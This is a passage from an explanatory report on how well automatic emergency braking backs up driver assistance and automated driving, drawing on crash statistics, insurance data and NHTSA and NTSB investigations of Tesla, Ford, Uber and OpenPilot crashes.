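| Warning and lane keeping: car leaves the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
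| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering: car leaves the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" means crashes with a reported injury, because police records contain few crashes without one. Police officers judged how severe the injuries were, so the severity categories are approximate.

AEB reduces moderate injuries more than it reduces crashes overall, probably because a slower impact can turn an injury crash into one that only damages the cars. PARTS could not separate this effect from that of preventing crashes entirely.

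The reduction is smaller for serious and fatal injuries, and the confidence intervals show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. PARTS suggests that these crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. The speed explanation would fit the track tests, where AEB was less dependable above 45 mph. There were too few deaths to calculate a stable estimate for fatal crashes alone.

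Pedestrian AEB also deals with threats ahead, but its measured effect is closer to that of lane keeping. A person is harder to detect than a car and may step into the road too late for braking to help. The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustments. The raw counts in the January study give a 26 percent reduction, while the adjusted result is 9 percent, with an interval of 3 to 14 percent.

An earlier IIHS study found a 27 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*. PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom many early systems were not designed to detect, and some of its comparison cars had ordinary AEB. These differences may explain part of the gap between the two studies' results, but the effect on pedestrian crashes is still uncertain.

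### Why lane keeping prevents so few crashes

The forward and lateral results concern different functions, and PARTS didn't estimate how often AEB itself prevents a car from leaving the road.

In the German data, the share of collisions with oncoming traffic that began with a loss of control was more than 10 percentage points lower for cars with AEB, but AEB is probably not the main reason. UDV attributes the difference mainly to lane support, which 66 percent of the AEB cars and 2 percent of the others had, and to electronic stability control, which was also more common in the AEB cars.

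One explanation for the small effect of lane keeping is that drivers switch it off. The studies recorded which functions each car was built with, but not whether they were on during the crash. If half of the drivers had switched lane keeping off, a measured reduction of 5 percent would mean a reduction of about 10 percent for those who left it on.

Drivers switching off lane keeping cannot plausibly explain the whole difference between its effect and AEB's. Lane keeping would have to be off in about eight out of nine cars for its effect when on to match AEB's 49 percent. Drivers are also becoming less likely to switch it off, according to Auto Service World's *More drivers embrace lane departure prevention technology*, a report on an IIHS study.

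Lane keeping can also be unavailable in many situations even when it is switched on. It needs visible lane markings, and UDV notes that it typically starts working only at 60 or 72 km/h. In some crashes, the car is already skidding when it leaves its lane, so a small steering correction may achieve little. In recordings of everyday driving, loss of control came before 22 percent of road-departure crashes and 69 percent of lane-departure crashes (Ali, Terranova and colleagues, 2026, *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*).

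Judging by the same recordings, lane keeping seems best suited to drifts that seldom end in a crash. Most ordinary departures were at no more than 2 degrees to the lane. Crashes and near-crashes happened at steeper angles and lower speeds. The EU rule requires a car to correct drifts of up to 0.5 m/s, which corresponds to an angle of only 1.3 degrees at 80 km/h.

Lane keeping may have a larger effect on fatal crashes. NHTSA analyzed fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 and estimated that models with lane keeping were 24 percent less likely to be in a fatal single-vehicle road departure. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 42 percent, so the benefit could be very small or as large as AEB's effect on serious rear-end crashes. A larger effect on deaths is plausible because a gentle correction could save the life of a drowsy driver drifting off a fast road.

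All the PARTS estimates for lateral functions are sensitive to the adjustments. For cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping, the raw counts show a 32 percent reduction in road departures, which the adjustments cut to 5 percent. A moderate error in the adjustments could therefore double the estimate or eliminate it. The comparison with rear impacts is also weaker here, because road departures tend to happen on fast rural roads, while rear impacts are more typical of dense traffic.

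Side collisions between vehicles are even harder to assess. Police reports often don't identify which car left its lane first, so PARTS excluded sideswipes. The closest insurance figures come from Mazda cars with blind spot detection and an alert for traffic behind a reversing car. These cars had nearly 10 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 13 percent fewer for injuries to other people, but the two features were always fitted together, so their separate effects are unknown.

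In UDV's database, unintended lane departures account for about 7 percent of the crashes that cars caused but 43 percent of the deaths. The database includes few single-car crashes, so these shares don't describe all German traffic. They do suggest that a backstop could prevent half of all rear-end crashes and still leave a large share of deaths unaffected.

### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims include many minor crashes that the police never record. In March 2026, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate, compared model year 2015 to 2023 Mazdas that had different sets of assistance functions. Cars with front AEB and FCW alone had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9 percent fewer for injuries to others, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026).

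The 13 percent drop in claims is consistent with the 49 percent drop in front-to-rear crashes in PARTS because the claims also cover crashes in parking lots, at junctions and during lane changes, which front AEB mostly does not address. If about a quarter of the claims came from front-to-rear crashes, and AEB prevented 49 percent of those and no others, claims would fall by about 13 percent.

Cars with the most functions had 39 percent fewer property damage claims and 21 percent fewer injury claims, though the injury result was not statistically significant. The largest additional gains came with pedestrian AEB and with rear AEB, which brakes when the car is reversing. The cars with more functions were also newer and had better front AEB, so the 26-point difference in property damage claims cannot be attributed to the added functions alone.

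In a separate comparison of 2017 to 2022 models, cars with a bundle of assistance functions had almost 40 percent fewer property damage claims, but their average claim cost 15 percent more. Moore (2026) argues in *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* that the bundle mainly prevents slow crashes, so a higher proportion of the remaining crashes are fast.

PARTS, on the other hand, found AEB less effective on roads with lower speed limits. Both findings can be right, because a speed limit is a poor guide to how fast the cars were closing. A rear-end crash on a highway may happen at walking pace in a traffic jam. Rear AEB also accounts for some of the slow crashes in the insurance data.

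### Junctions, darkness, motorcycles and trucks

The term "junction crash" covers two situations that differ greatly for AEB. In one, a car runs into another that is waiting straight ahead at a junction. Such crashes made up 13 percent of the rear-end collisions in UDV's data without AEB and 2 percent with it, although the 2 percent was a single crash. PARTS found AEB somewhat less effective against front-to-rear crashes at junctions than elsewhere.

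UDV found no effect of AEB on crashes in which a car turns into or crosses another car's path. Of the cars with AEB, 9 percent had braked before the crash, compared with 20 percent of those without it, which suggests that AEB seldom reacted. Among drivers mainly responsible for such a crash, 43 percent of those with AEB had just pulled away from a stop, compared with 10 percent of those without.

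Only 111 cars with AEB were in these crashes, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The cars were first registered in 2017 on average, and newer designs may do better. Collision Repair Mag, a trade magazine, reports that 94 percent of model year 2023 vehicles had some form of AEB, but 34 percent had AEB designed for junctions. Crash statistics mostly cover older systems, so AAA's track tests are better evidence about current ones.

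PARTS found that AEB is also less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on wet roads and on curves. It examined these conditions one at a time, but they often occur together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that in a later PARTS study, AEB cars were overrepresented among those that hit the vehicle ahead on curves and on slippery or wintry roads.

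PARTS detected no difference in how well pedestrian AEB worked by day and by night. This is weak evidence that darkness doesn't matter, because the study included only 4,168 pedestrian crashes with equipped cars. Track tests and the earlier IIHS research both found worse performance at night.

PARTS also found smaller reductions when the struck vehicle was a motorcycle, a bus or a truck other than a pickup. The samples were small, but the result is plausible because these vehicles look different from the cars used in most tests. UDV found no benefit in crashes with motorcycles, though only 21 of those crashes involved a car with AEB.

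### Whether partial automation adds a benefit

PARTS found no clear additional benefit from lane centering, which steers continuously and so could prevent a drift before lane keeping has to correct it. Road-departure crashes fell by 5.3 percent in cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping, and by 4.4 percent in cars that also had lane centering. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 9.2 percent without lane centering and 10.6 percent with it. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely in both cases.

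These figures don't rule out a benefit while lane centering is switched on. Drivers may use it mostly on good highways, where few cars leave the road. If it were on for 10 percent of the road departures that would otherwise occur, and prevented half of those, the total would fall by only 5 percent. It could also cause some crashes that offset those it prevents, for example if drivers pay less attention.

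The insurance data can't settle the question either. Mazda's most comprehensive package included ACC but not lane centering, and HLDI did not estimate ACC's effect separately. Adding an alert for tired or distracted drivers brought no further reduction in claims. IIHS points out that the alert activates only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph, so it may have had little opportunity to help.

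The statistical evidence that AEB prevents crashes is therefore good, but there is no comparable evidence that combining ACC with lane centering prevents additional crashes. For a buyer who already has AEB, a Level 2 system is better justified as a convenience than as a safety feature.

### From distracted drivers to failed perception

The 49 percent reduction mostly measures how well AEB and FCW prevent crashes when human drivers have failed to brake in time. The reduction would be smaller if the same cause impaired both a Level 2 system and AEB, falling to 29 percent with the 40 percent overlap from the earlier reliability example.

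Human and AEB failures are not fully independent either. Both become more common in the dark, so the 49 percent already reflects some overlap. That overlap is probably smaller than the one between two programs that share a camera.

Level 2 systems also change which emergencies AEB handles. ACC already brakes for most ordinary cars ahead, so the cases it misses are more likely to involve an unusual vehicle, a sudden cut-in or poor visibility. Suppose AEB prevents 60 percent of crashes in easy cases and 20 percent in hard ones. If three quarters of human failures are easy cases, AEB prevents 50 percent of the resulting crashes. If three quarters of machine failures are hard cases, AEB prevents only 30 percent of the crashes that result from them, even with completely independent sensors.

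Some of the 49 percent benefit comes from drivers responding to the warning, and this part may also be lost. A supervisor who has stopped watching the road may react to the alert more slowly than someone who is driving, or not at all. If a third of the benefit came from drivers who braked or steered after the alert, automatic braking alone would account for about 33 of the 49 percentage points.

AEB should arguably also work better when a computer is driving, because the computer can pass control to AEB within a fraction of a second, while a distracted person may need 2 seconds or more to respond. This is an advantage over a handover to a human, but a smaller one over today's AEB, which doesn't wait for the driver to hand over control.

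An automated system could also help AEB brake earlier by sending it the car's planned path. AEB would then have less need to delay hard braking in case the car is about to steer around the obstacle. At highway speeds, avoiding that delay can prevent a severe impact.

Both advantages depend on the automated system detecting either the obstacle or its own fault. If the software misclassifies a truck as an overhead sign, it will not request braking, and the path it passes to AEB will lead into the truck.

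The crash figures carry over better to a control failure, because AEB then has intact data, as it does with a distracted driver. The estimate could still be too high if a wrong throttle command overrides AEB. UDV lists steering and pressing the wrong pedal among the ways drivers unintentionally override it.

None of these adjustments can be precise, because the crash data don't show which failure came first. The PARTS records don't indicate whether AEB was on, whether it braked, or whether ACC and lane centering were controlling the car. PARTS is adding data transmitted by the cars, which could provide this information. To measure how often AEB corrects a perception failure, researchers would also need a record of what the driving software detected in the last seconds before each crash and near-crash.

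## Crash investigations where automation was driving

Unlike crash statistics, investigations of individual crashes sometimes include a record of what the car detected in the last seconds before impact and whether it braked. In the best-documented cases, AEB failed because it didn't recognize the obstacle or recognized it too late to stop. In others, a company had switched AEB off or the driver may have overridden it.

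None of these cases reveals how often AEB works when automation fails, because the crashes it prevents seldom reach investigators.

### Teslas at emergency scenes

In the best-known pattern, Teslas drove into police cars, fire trucks and road-maintenance trucks while Autopilot was on. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering, which Tesla calls Autosteer. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 such crashes between January 2018 and January 2022, all on controlled-access highways.

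FCW activated just before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and AEB intervened in about half, so the collision functions detected at least some of the vehicles that Autopilot was driving toward. But on average, Autopilot stayed in control until less than a second before the first impact.

NHTSA does not report when AEB began braking or how much it slowed the car. To stop from 70 mph (113 km/h) at 9 m/s², a car has to start braking 1.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit an obstacle. If it starts 1 second before, it still hits the obstacle at 46 mph. Braking then removes more than half of the car's kinetic energy, which could save a life, but NHTSA still records the crash.

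The drivers were a weak safeguard, even though most were apparently doing what the car required of them. Where video existed, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although the cars detected hands on the wheel in every case. In nine of the 11, Autopilot gave no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before impact, and in four of those it gave none at all.

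In about half of these crashes, then, AEB detected the threat but did not act in time. In the rest, it either missed the threat or detected it with too little confidence to brake, and NHTSA's summary doesn't distinguish between the two. The summary mentions no case in which another command canceled the braking.

### What braking could have done in 467 Tesla crashes

NHTSA went on to review 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash had nothing to do with the investigation. The remaining 467 fell into three groups, for which NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the details:

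| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes listed | What braking could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 | Prevention, if AEB recognized the obstacle in time |
| The car lost grip and left its lane | 145 | None | Mainly a slower impact |
| The driver's steering switched off Autosteer and the car left its lane | 111 | None | Little, unless something detected the departure |

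Cars in the frontal group usually had enough time to brake. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least 2 seconds in 101 and for at least 5 seconds in 59. A car at 70 mph needs 1.7 seconds on a dry road and about 3.1 seconds on a wet one. Too little distance can therefore explain only a minority of these crashes, and late or missing recognition probably explains more.

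This comparison is slightly biased against AEB, because a driver can see a truck waiting to cross the highway long before it enters the car's path, but AEB should not brake for the truck until it does.

In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. This supports the earlier caution that a warning may do little to help a driver who has stopped watching the road.

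The second group consists of cars that lost grip, for example on wet roads. NHTSA found that they generally left the lane almost immediately and often hit a barrier. AEB had little to measure before the skid began, and hard braking during a skid uses some of the remaining grip that the car needs for steering. Slowing down beforehand would have helped more. The sideways grip a car needs on a curve rises with the square of its speed, so driving 20 percent slower reduces it by 36 percent. But the driver or the Level 2 system has to choose a safe speed for a wet curve, and AEB has no target from which to calculate one.

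In the third group, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, apparently without meaning to, while cruise control held the car's speed. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analyzed in detail, 43 happened within 5 seconds of the override. A stop from 70 mph takes 3.5 seconds even with immediate full braking, so braking could have prevented some of these crashes at most. Automatic braking would also have needed something to trigger it, but the road ahead may have been empty, and a firm turn of the wheel normally means that the driver wants control. Slowing the car whenever Autosteer switched off would have given the driver some extra time, and steering the car back into its lane would have been better still.

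Road departures make up 256 of the 467 crashes, or 55 percent, yet NHTSA lists all 13 fatal crashes in the frontal group. In UDV's German data, by contrast, unintended lane departures accounted for 43 percent of deaths. One possible reason is that drivers use Autopilot mostly on divided highways, where a drifting car hits a barrier instead of oncoming traffic. Thirteen fatal crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that better AEB could prevent much of the worst harm from this type of automation.

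NHTSA sorted the crashes by how they happened, but its analysis doesn't include how often AEB braked in the 211 frontal ones, so these numbers don't give a success rate for AEB. Tesla's December 2023 recall covered all its cars with Autopilot and was meant to improve the warnings that keep drivers attentive. The investigation did not lead to a change in AEB.

### Crossing trucks and a highway barrier

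The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates selected crashes in depth. According to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the first fatal crash with driving automation engaged happened in 2016 near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot was traveling at 74 mph (119 km/h) when a truck turned left across the highway. The car struck the side of the truck's trailer and passed underneath it.

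The NTSB concluded that the car's systems did not identify the truck crossing its path, and that Tesla had not designed them to do so. Autopilot did not slow the car, FCW gave no alert and AEB did not brake. At that speed, full braking would have had to begin 1.8 seconds before impact, but neither the timing nor the brakes mattered in this case because AEB could not recognize the threat. The same was true of the cars that did not respond to crossing traffic in AAA's 2022 junction tests.

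Newer cars have had similar crashes. In July 2023, a 2023 Tesla Model Y on Autopilot hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck early enough to avoid it. The agency does not describe what AEB did, so its account does not establish that AEB failed for the same reason as in Williston.

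The March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, began as a lateral failure, when Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane near where an exit lane splits off to the left. The car entered the marked area between the two roads, which ends at a concrete barrier with a crash attenuator, a metal cushion meant to absorb impacts. With no vehicle ahead any longer, the car accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph in the last 3 seconds before it hit the attenuator, and the driver died.

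The NTSB traced the steering error to limits in how Autopilot's vision software followed the lane. It also found that Tesla had not designed the collision functions to detect an attenuator. They did not detect this one, so FCW and AEB stayed inactive. (A secondhand account mentioned earlier, of a barrier that a Tesla's sensors detected but its software ignored, may refer to this crash, but that isn't what the NTSB found.)

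Braking alone could have saved this driver, even though the original error was in the steering. The car was roughly 90 meters from the attenuator when it began to accelerate, and stopping from 62 mph takes 43 meters. After a lane departure, AEB can therefore still have enough time to stop the car before it hits an object ahead, provided that it responds to that object. Tests with car and pedestrian targets do not establish that AEB would respond to a barrier.

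### Two Fords on dark highways

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary cars at night, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets them take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collisions.

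The first crash was in San Antonio, Texas, where a Ford traveling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda stopped in the center lane. The road was lit, and the Honda had been in the line of sight for 1,300 feet (about 400 meters), or 12 seconds. The driver had been looking mainly at the car's central screen. He looked at the road for about 1 of the last 5 seconds before the crash.

In Philadelphia, a Ford was traveling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. The Ford hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra, whose driver had apparently pulled up to help another motorist. This car recorded more data than the one in San Antonio, including which vehicle its combined camera and radar system identified as the one ahead:

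| Time before impact | What the Ford recorded |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 49 feet (15 meters) ahead, with low confidence that it was a threat |
| 0.2 seconds or less | A request for a collision warning, but none for braking |

Two seconds before impact, the Ford was 64 meters from the Elantra. Full braking from 72 mph takes 58 meters, so AEB had almost no time left to prevent the crash, and the system was still following the car that had swerved away. By the time it registered the Elantra, even instant full braking would only have cut the impact speed to 62 mph.

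The camera never identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar alone. A radar detection alone was not enough for Ford's AEB to brake. The radar was correct, but its detection came so late that ignoring it did little harm in itself.

### A gap that Ford had built in

The Fords' ACC did not react because Ford designed it to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph, according to the NTSB, or from 62 mph, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). Ford was concerned that signs or bridges might cause sudden braking. The owner's manual warns that ACC is not a collision avoidance system but does not mention this speed threshold.

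At 70 mph, AEB was therefore the only automatic function that could respond to a stopped car, rather than a backup to ACC. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. For this hazard, the car relied entirely on the driver, whom BlueCruise allowed to keep both hands off the wheel.

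The NTSB argues that AEB and FCW would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia if the Ford had been traveling at 45 mph. This is plausible because the model did well in track tests at similar speeds. But if the Ford had still recognized the Elantra only from 15 meters away, it would have hit the Elantra at 26 mph despite full braking. Traveling at 45 mph would have prevented the crash only if the software had also recognized the Elantra from farther away, which it might have done with more processing time.

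Partial braking could still have greatly reduced the risk of serious or fatal injury. The NTSB calculated that if a car can stop just in time from 62 mph, the same car braking at the same distance from 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. Citing a study of US crashes, it put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent for an impact at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

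The agency also concludes that the upcoming US standard, FMVSS 127, addresses the circumstances of both crashes. That seems too optimistic, because the standard doesn't test braking for other vehicles in the dark and doesn't limit the impact speed for a car travelling at 74 mph.

Ford also lets drivers switch AEB off while BlueCruise is running, and the NTSB wants the company to remove that option from new vehicles. This makes sense because the option lets drivers remove a layer of protection just when they may be least attentive. The change would not have affected the outcome here, since AEB was on in both cars. Limiting speed would probably help more. The version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel works at up to 113 mph, far above the speeds covered by any AEB test.

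Testing ACC itself would also help. According to the NTSB, Euro NCAP now tests how a car under ACC approaches a stationary vehicle, at speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph). Such a test would reveal a cutoff like Ford's, but neither NHTSA nor IIHS evaluates ACC in its ratings.

Like darkness, glare and airborne particles can cause the driving system and AEB to fail together. In 2026, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Tesla driver assistance system that can also change lanes and obey traffic signals. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that glare or airborne particles were impairing its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. An AEB system that used the same cameras would also be impaired, and the driver would not be warned that it could no longer be relied on.

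### When AEB is off or overruled

The strongest crash evidence for an independent AEB comes from a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when the car's AEB was switched off. An Uber test vehicle, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and automated driving system, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The safety operator was looking at a phone.

According to the NTSB's reconstruction, Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when there was ample time to stop. But it alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her earlier movement history each time the classification changed. It therefore could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at about 43 mph. Under ideal conditions, a car at that speed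 must begin full braking at least 1.1 seconds before impact to stop in time.

Uber had programmed the system to wait 1 second before reacting to an emergency, to reduce false alarms. That delay used up almost all the time left before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both during automated driving. Uber's added radar could interfere with Volvo's, and the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems asked for braking. The NTSB reported that Volvo simulated the crash with the factory system active, using 20 variations in how the woman moved. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

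The 20 runs do not establish a general success rate of 85 percent, because they were all variations of one crash. They also came from the company that made the AEB, and a simulation may overstate how well the AEB performs on a dark road. Still, the result shows that a simpler system with separate sensors might have stopped the car when Uber's system failed. Uber's system had failed mainly because it did not classify the object ahead consistently. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radar and agreed with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, so that the factory AEB could stay on.

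The same question applies to OpenPilot, the driver assistance software used in several of the experiments described earlier. On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Comma.ai, the company behind it, after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured eleven. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the investigation covers about 30,000 devices. NHTSA has confirmed that the device was on or engaged in several of the crashes, and says that OpenPilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

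One of the two fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its lights flashing, and two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. The device was running FrogPilot, a version of OpenPilot modified by outside developers, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report. 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), another Chinese news report, adds that such versions bypass some of the official safety limits. Flaws in a modified version may not exist in OpenPilot itself.

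It is unclear whether the cars' own AEB was active in these five crashes. This matters because Comma.ai deliberately limits how hard OpenPilot can brake. At the limit of 3.5 m/s² used in the earlier simulation, a stop from 70 mph takes 140 meters, compared with 54 meters at the 9 m/s² that emergency braking can reach. OpenPilot might recognize a stopped vehicle too late to stop with its own limited braking, and the factory AEB would have to supply the rest. Some cars disable their AEB while OpenPilot is driving, but the Toyota Camry in the cardboard-box trial did not.

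If AEB was off in the five crashes, they are evidence against installing a device that disables it. If AEB was on, the crashes would be real-world examples of what the Lexus trial suggested, that factory AEB can fail to stop a car that OpenPilot is driving into an obstacle. NHTSA is still at the first stage of its investigation and could use the cars' crash recorders to determine whether AEB was on.

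In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had turned on FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to preliminary NTSB findings in Shepardson's *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026). The car was going more than 70 mph on a residential street with a 30 mph limit.

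This was a control failure by a person, so it provides little evidence of how well FSD perceives the road. The findings do not mention AEB. If AEB recognized the house as an obstacle, the pressed accelerator may have canceled its braking, as it can in most cars. But AEB may not have reacted to the house at all, so the crash cannot be counted as a failure of authority until investigators establish that AEB commanded braking.

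### Why prevented crashes are missing from the files

Crash investigations miss most of the collisions that AEB prevents. When AEB stops a car behind a parked fire truck, there is usually no police report and nothing to investigate, so crash files can't be used to estimate how often AEB succeeds.

Consider two imaginary versions of AEB, each of which faces 1,000 cases in which a Level 2 system drives toward a stopped vehicle:

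| Outcome | Good AEB | Poor AEB |
|---|---|---|
| AEB stops the car in time | 900 | 0 |
| AEB brakes, but the car still crashes | 50 | 500 |
| AEB does not brake and the car crashes | 50 | 500 |
| Share of crashes in which AEB braked | 50% | 50% |

In both versions, AEB braked in half of the crashes, the same share as in the 16 Tesla crashes at emergency scenes. That share could therefore come from an AEB system that prevents 90 percent of crashes or from one that prevents none. Telling the two apart would require knowing both the total number of crashes and how often the automation had driven toward a stopped vehicle.

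Crash data can also miss AEB's partial successes. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. If AEB slows a car from 60 to 10 mph before impact, the airbags may not deploy and Tesla may never learn of the crash. The files therefore overrepresent cases where AEB did nothing relative to those where it reduced the severity of the crash.

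Carmakers can also miss severe crashes, for example if the impact breaks the car's antenna. The NTSB found that Ford's data transmissions did not include direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that carmakers differ widely in how they learn about crashes. Comparing companies by their number of reported crashes could therefore make the one that collects the most data look less safe.

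Data on near-misses would correct part of this bias, and NHTSA's Ford investigation includes some. By January 2025, NHTSA had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving Ford and Lincoln vehicles with BlueCruise or a related system. Many drivers complained that ACC had not responded to a stopped or slow vehicle. They often wrote that they had to brake hard themselves, or that Pre-Collision Assist, Ford's name for its collision warning and AEB functions, had intervened to prevent a crash.

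These reports are rare direct evidence that a production AEB sometimes responds to hazards the automation misses, even though Ford's ACC and AEB both use a camera and radar. One explanation is that ACC is designed not to respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at high speed. The sensors may still detect such a vehicle, so AEB can brake for it.

The reports can't be used to calculate a success rate for AEB because NHTSA does not say how many of them involved an AEB intervention. Drivers also choose what to report, and they are more likely to complain about a frightening stop than a smooth one. Some may have mistaken hard braking by adaptive cruise control for AEB.

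Robotaxi companies are better placed to count successes, because they operate their own fleets and know how far each vehicle drives. They could record each time a separate braking layer overrode the main driving system and check afterward whether the threat was real. Zoox, whose robotaxis have such a layer, has not published such a count.

The public learns mostly about crashes. In 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a developer of automated vehicles, after crashes in Dallas and Austin, Texas. Videos show Avride's cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them and failing to slow down for slow or stopped vehicles ahead. AEB could in principle help when a car fails to slow down, but it could do little about the lane changes. The videos can't show how many similar errors a backstop corrected.

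A 2021 NHTSA standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 and automated driving systems. The agency has asked for comments on extending and changing the order, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential. The order helped NHTSA find the OpenPilot crashes, so keeping it would preserve a useful way to spot problems. But more complete crash reports would not make up for the lack of data on near-misses.

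The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require cars with Level 2 systems to record whether the automation was on, what alerts it gave and whether the collision-avoidance functions had a fault. Such data proved useful in the Philadelphia crash, where two seconds of voluntarily recorded data showed that AEB had detected the Elantra but had not treated the detection as reliable. Estimating how well AEB backs up automation would also require cars to save these data whenever AEB brakes hard without a crash and whenever a driver has to brake hard because the automation did not. Researchers could then calculate how often AEB prevented a crash when the automation had failed and the driver had not intervened.
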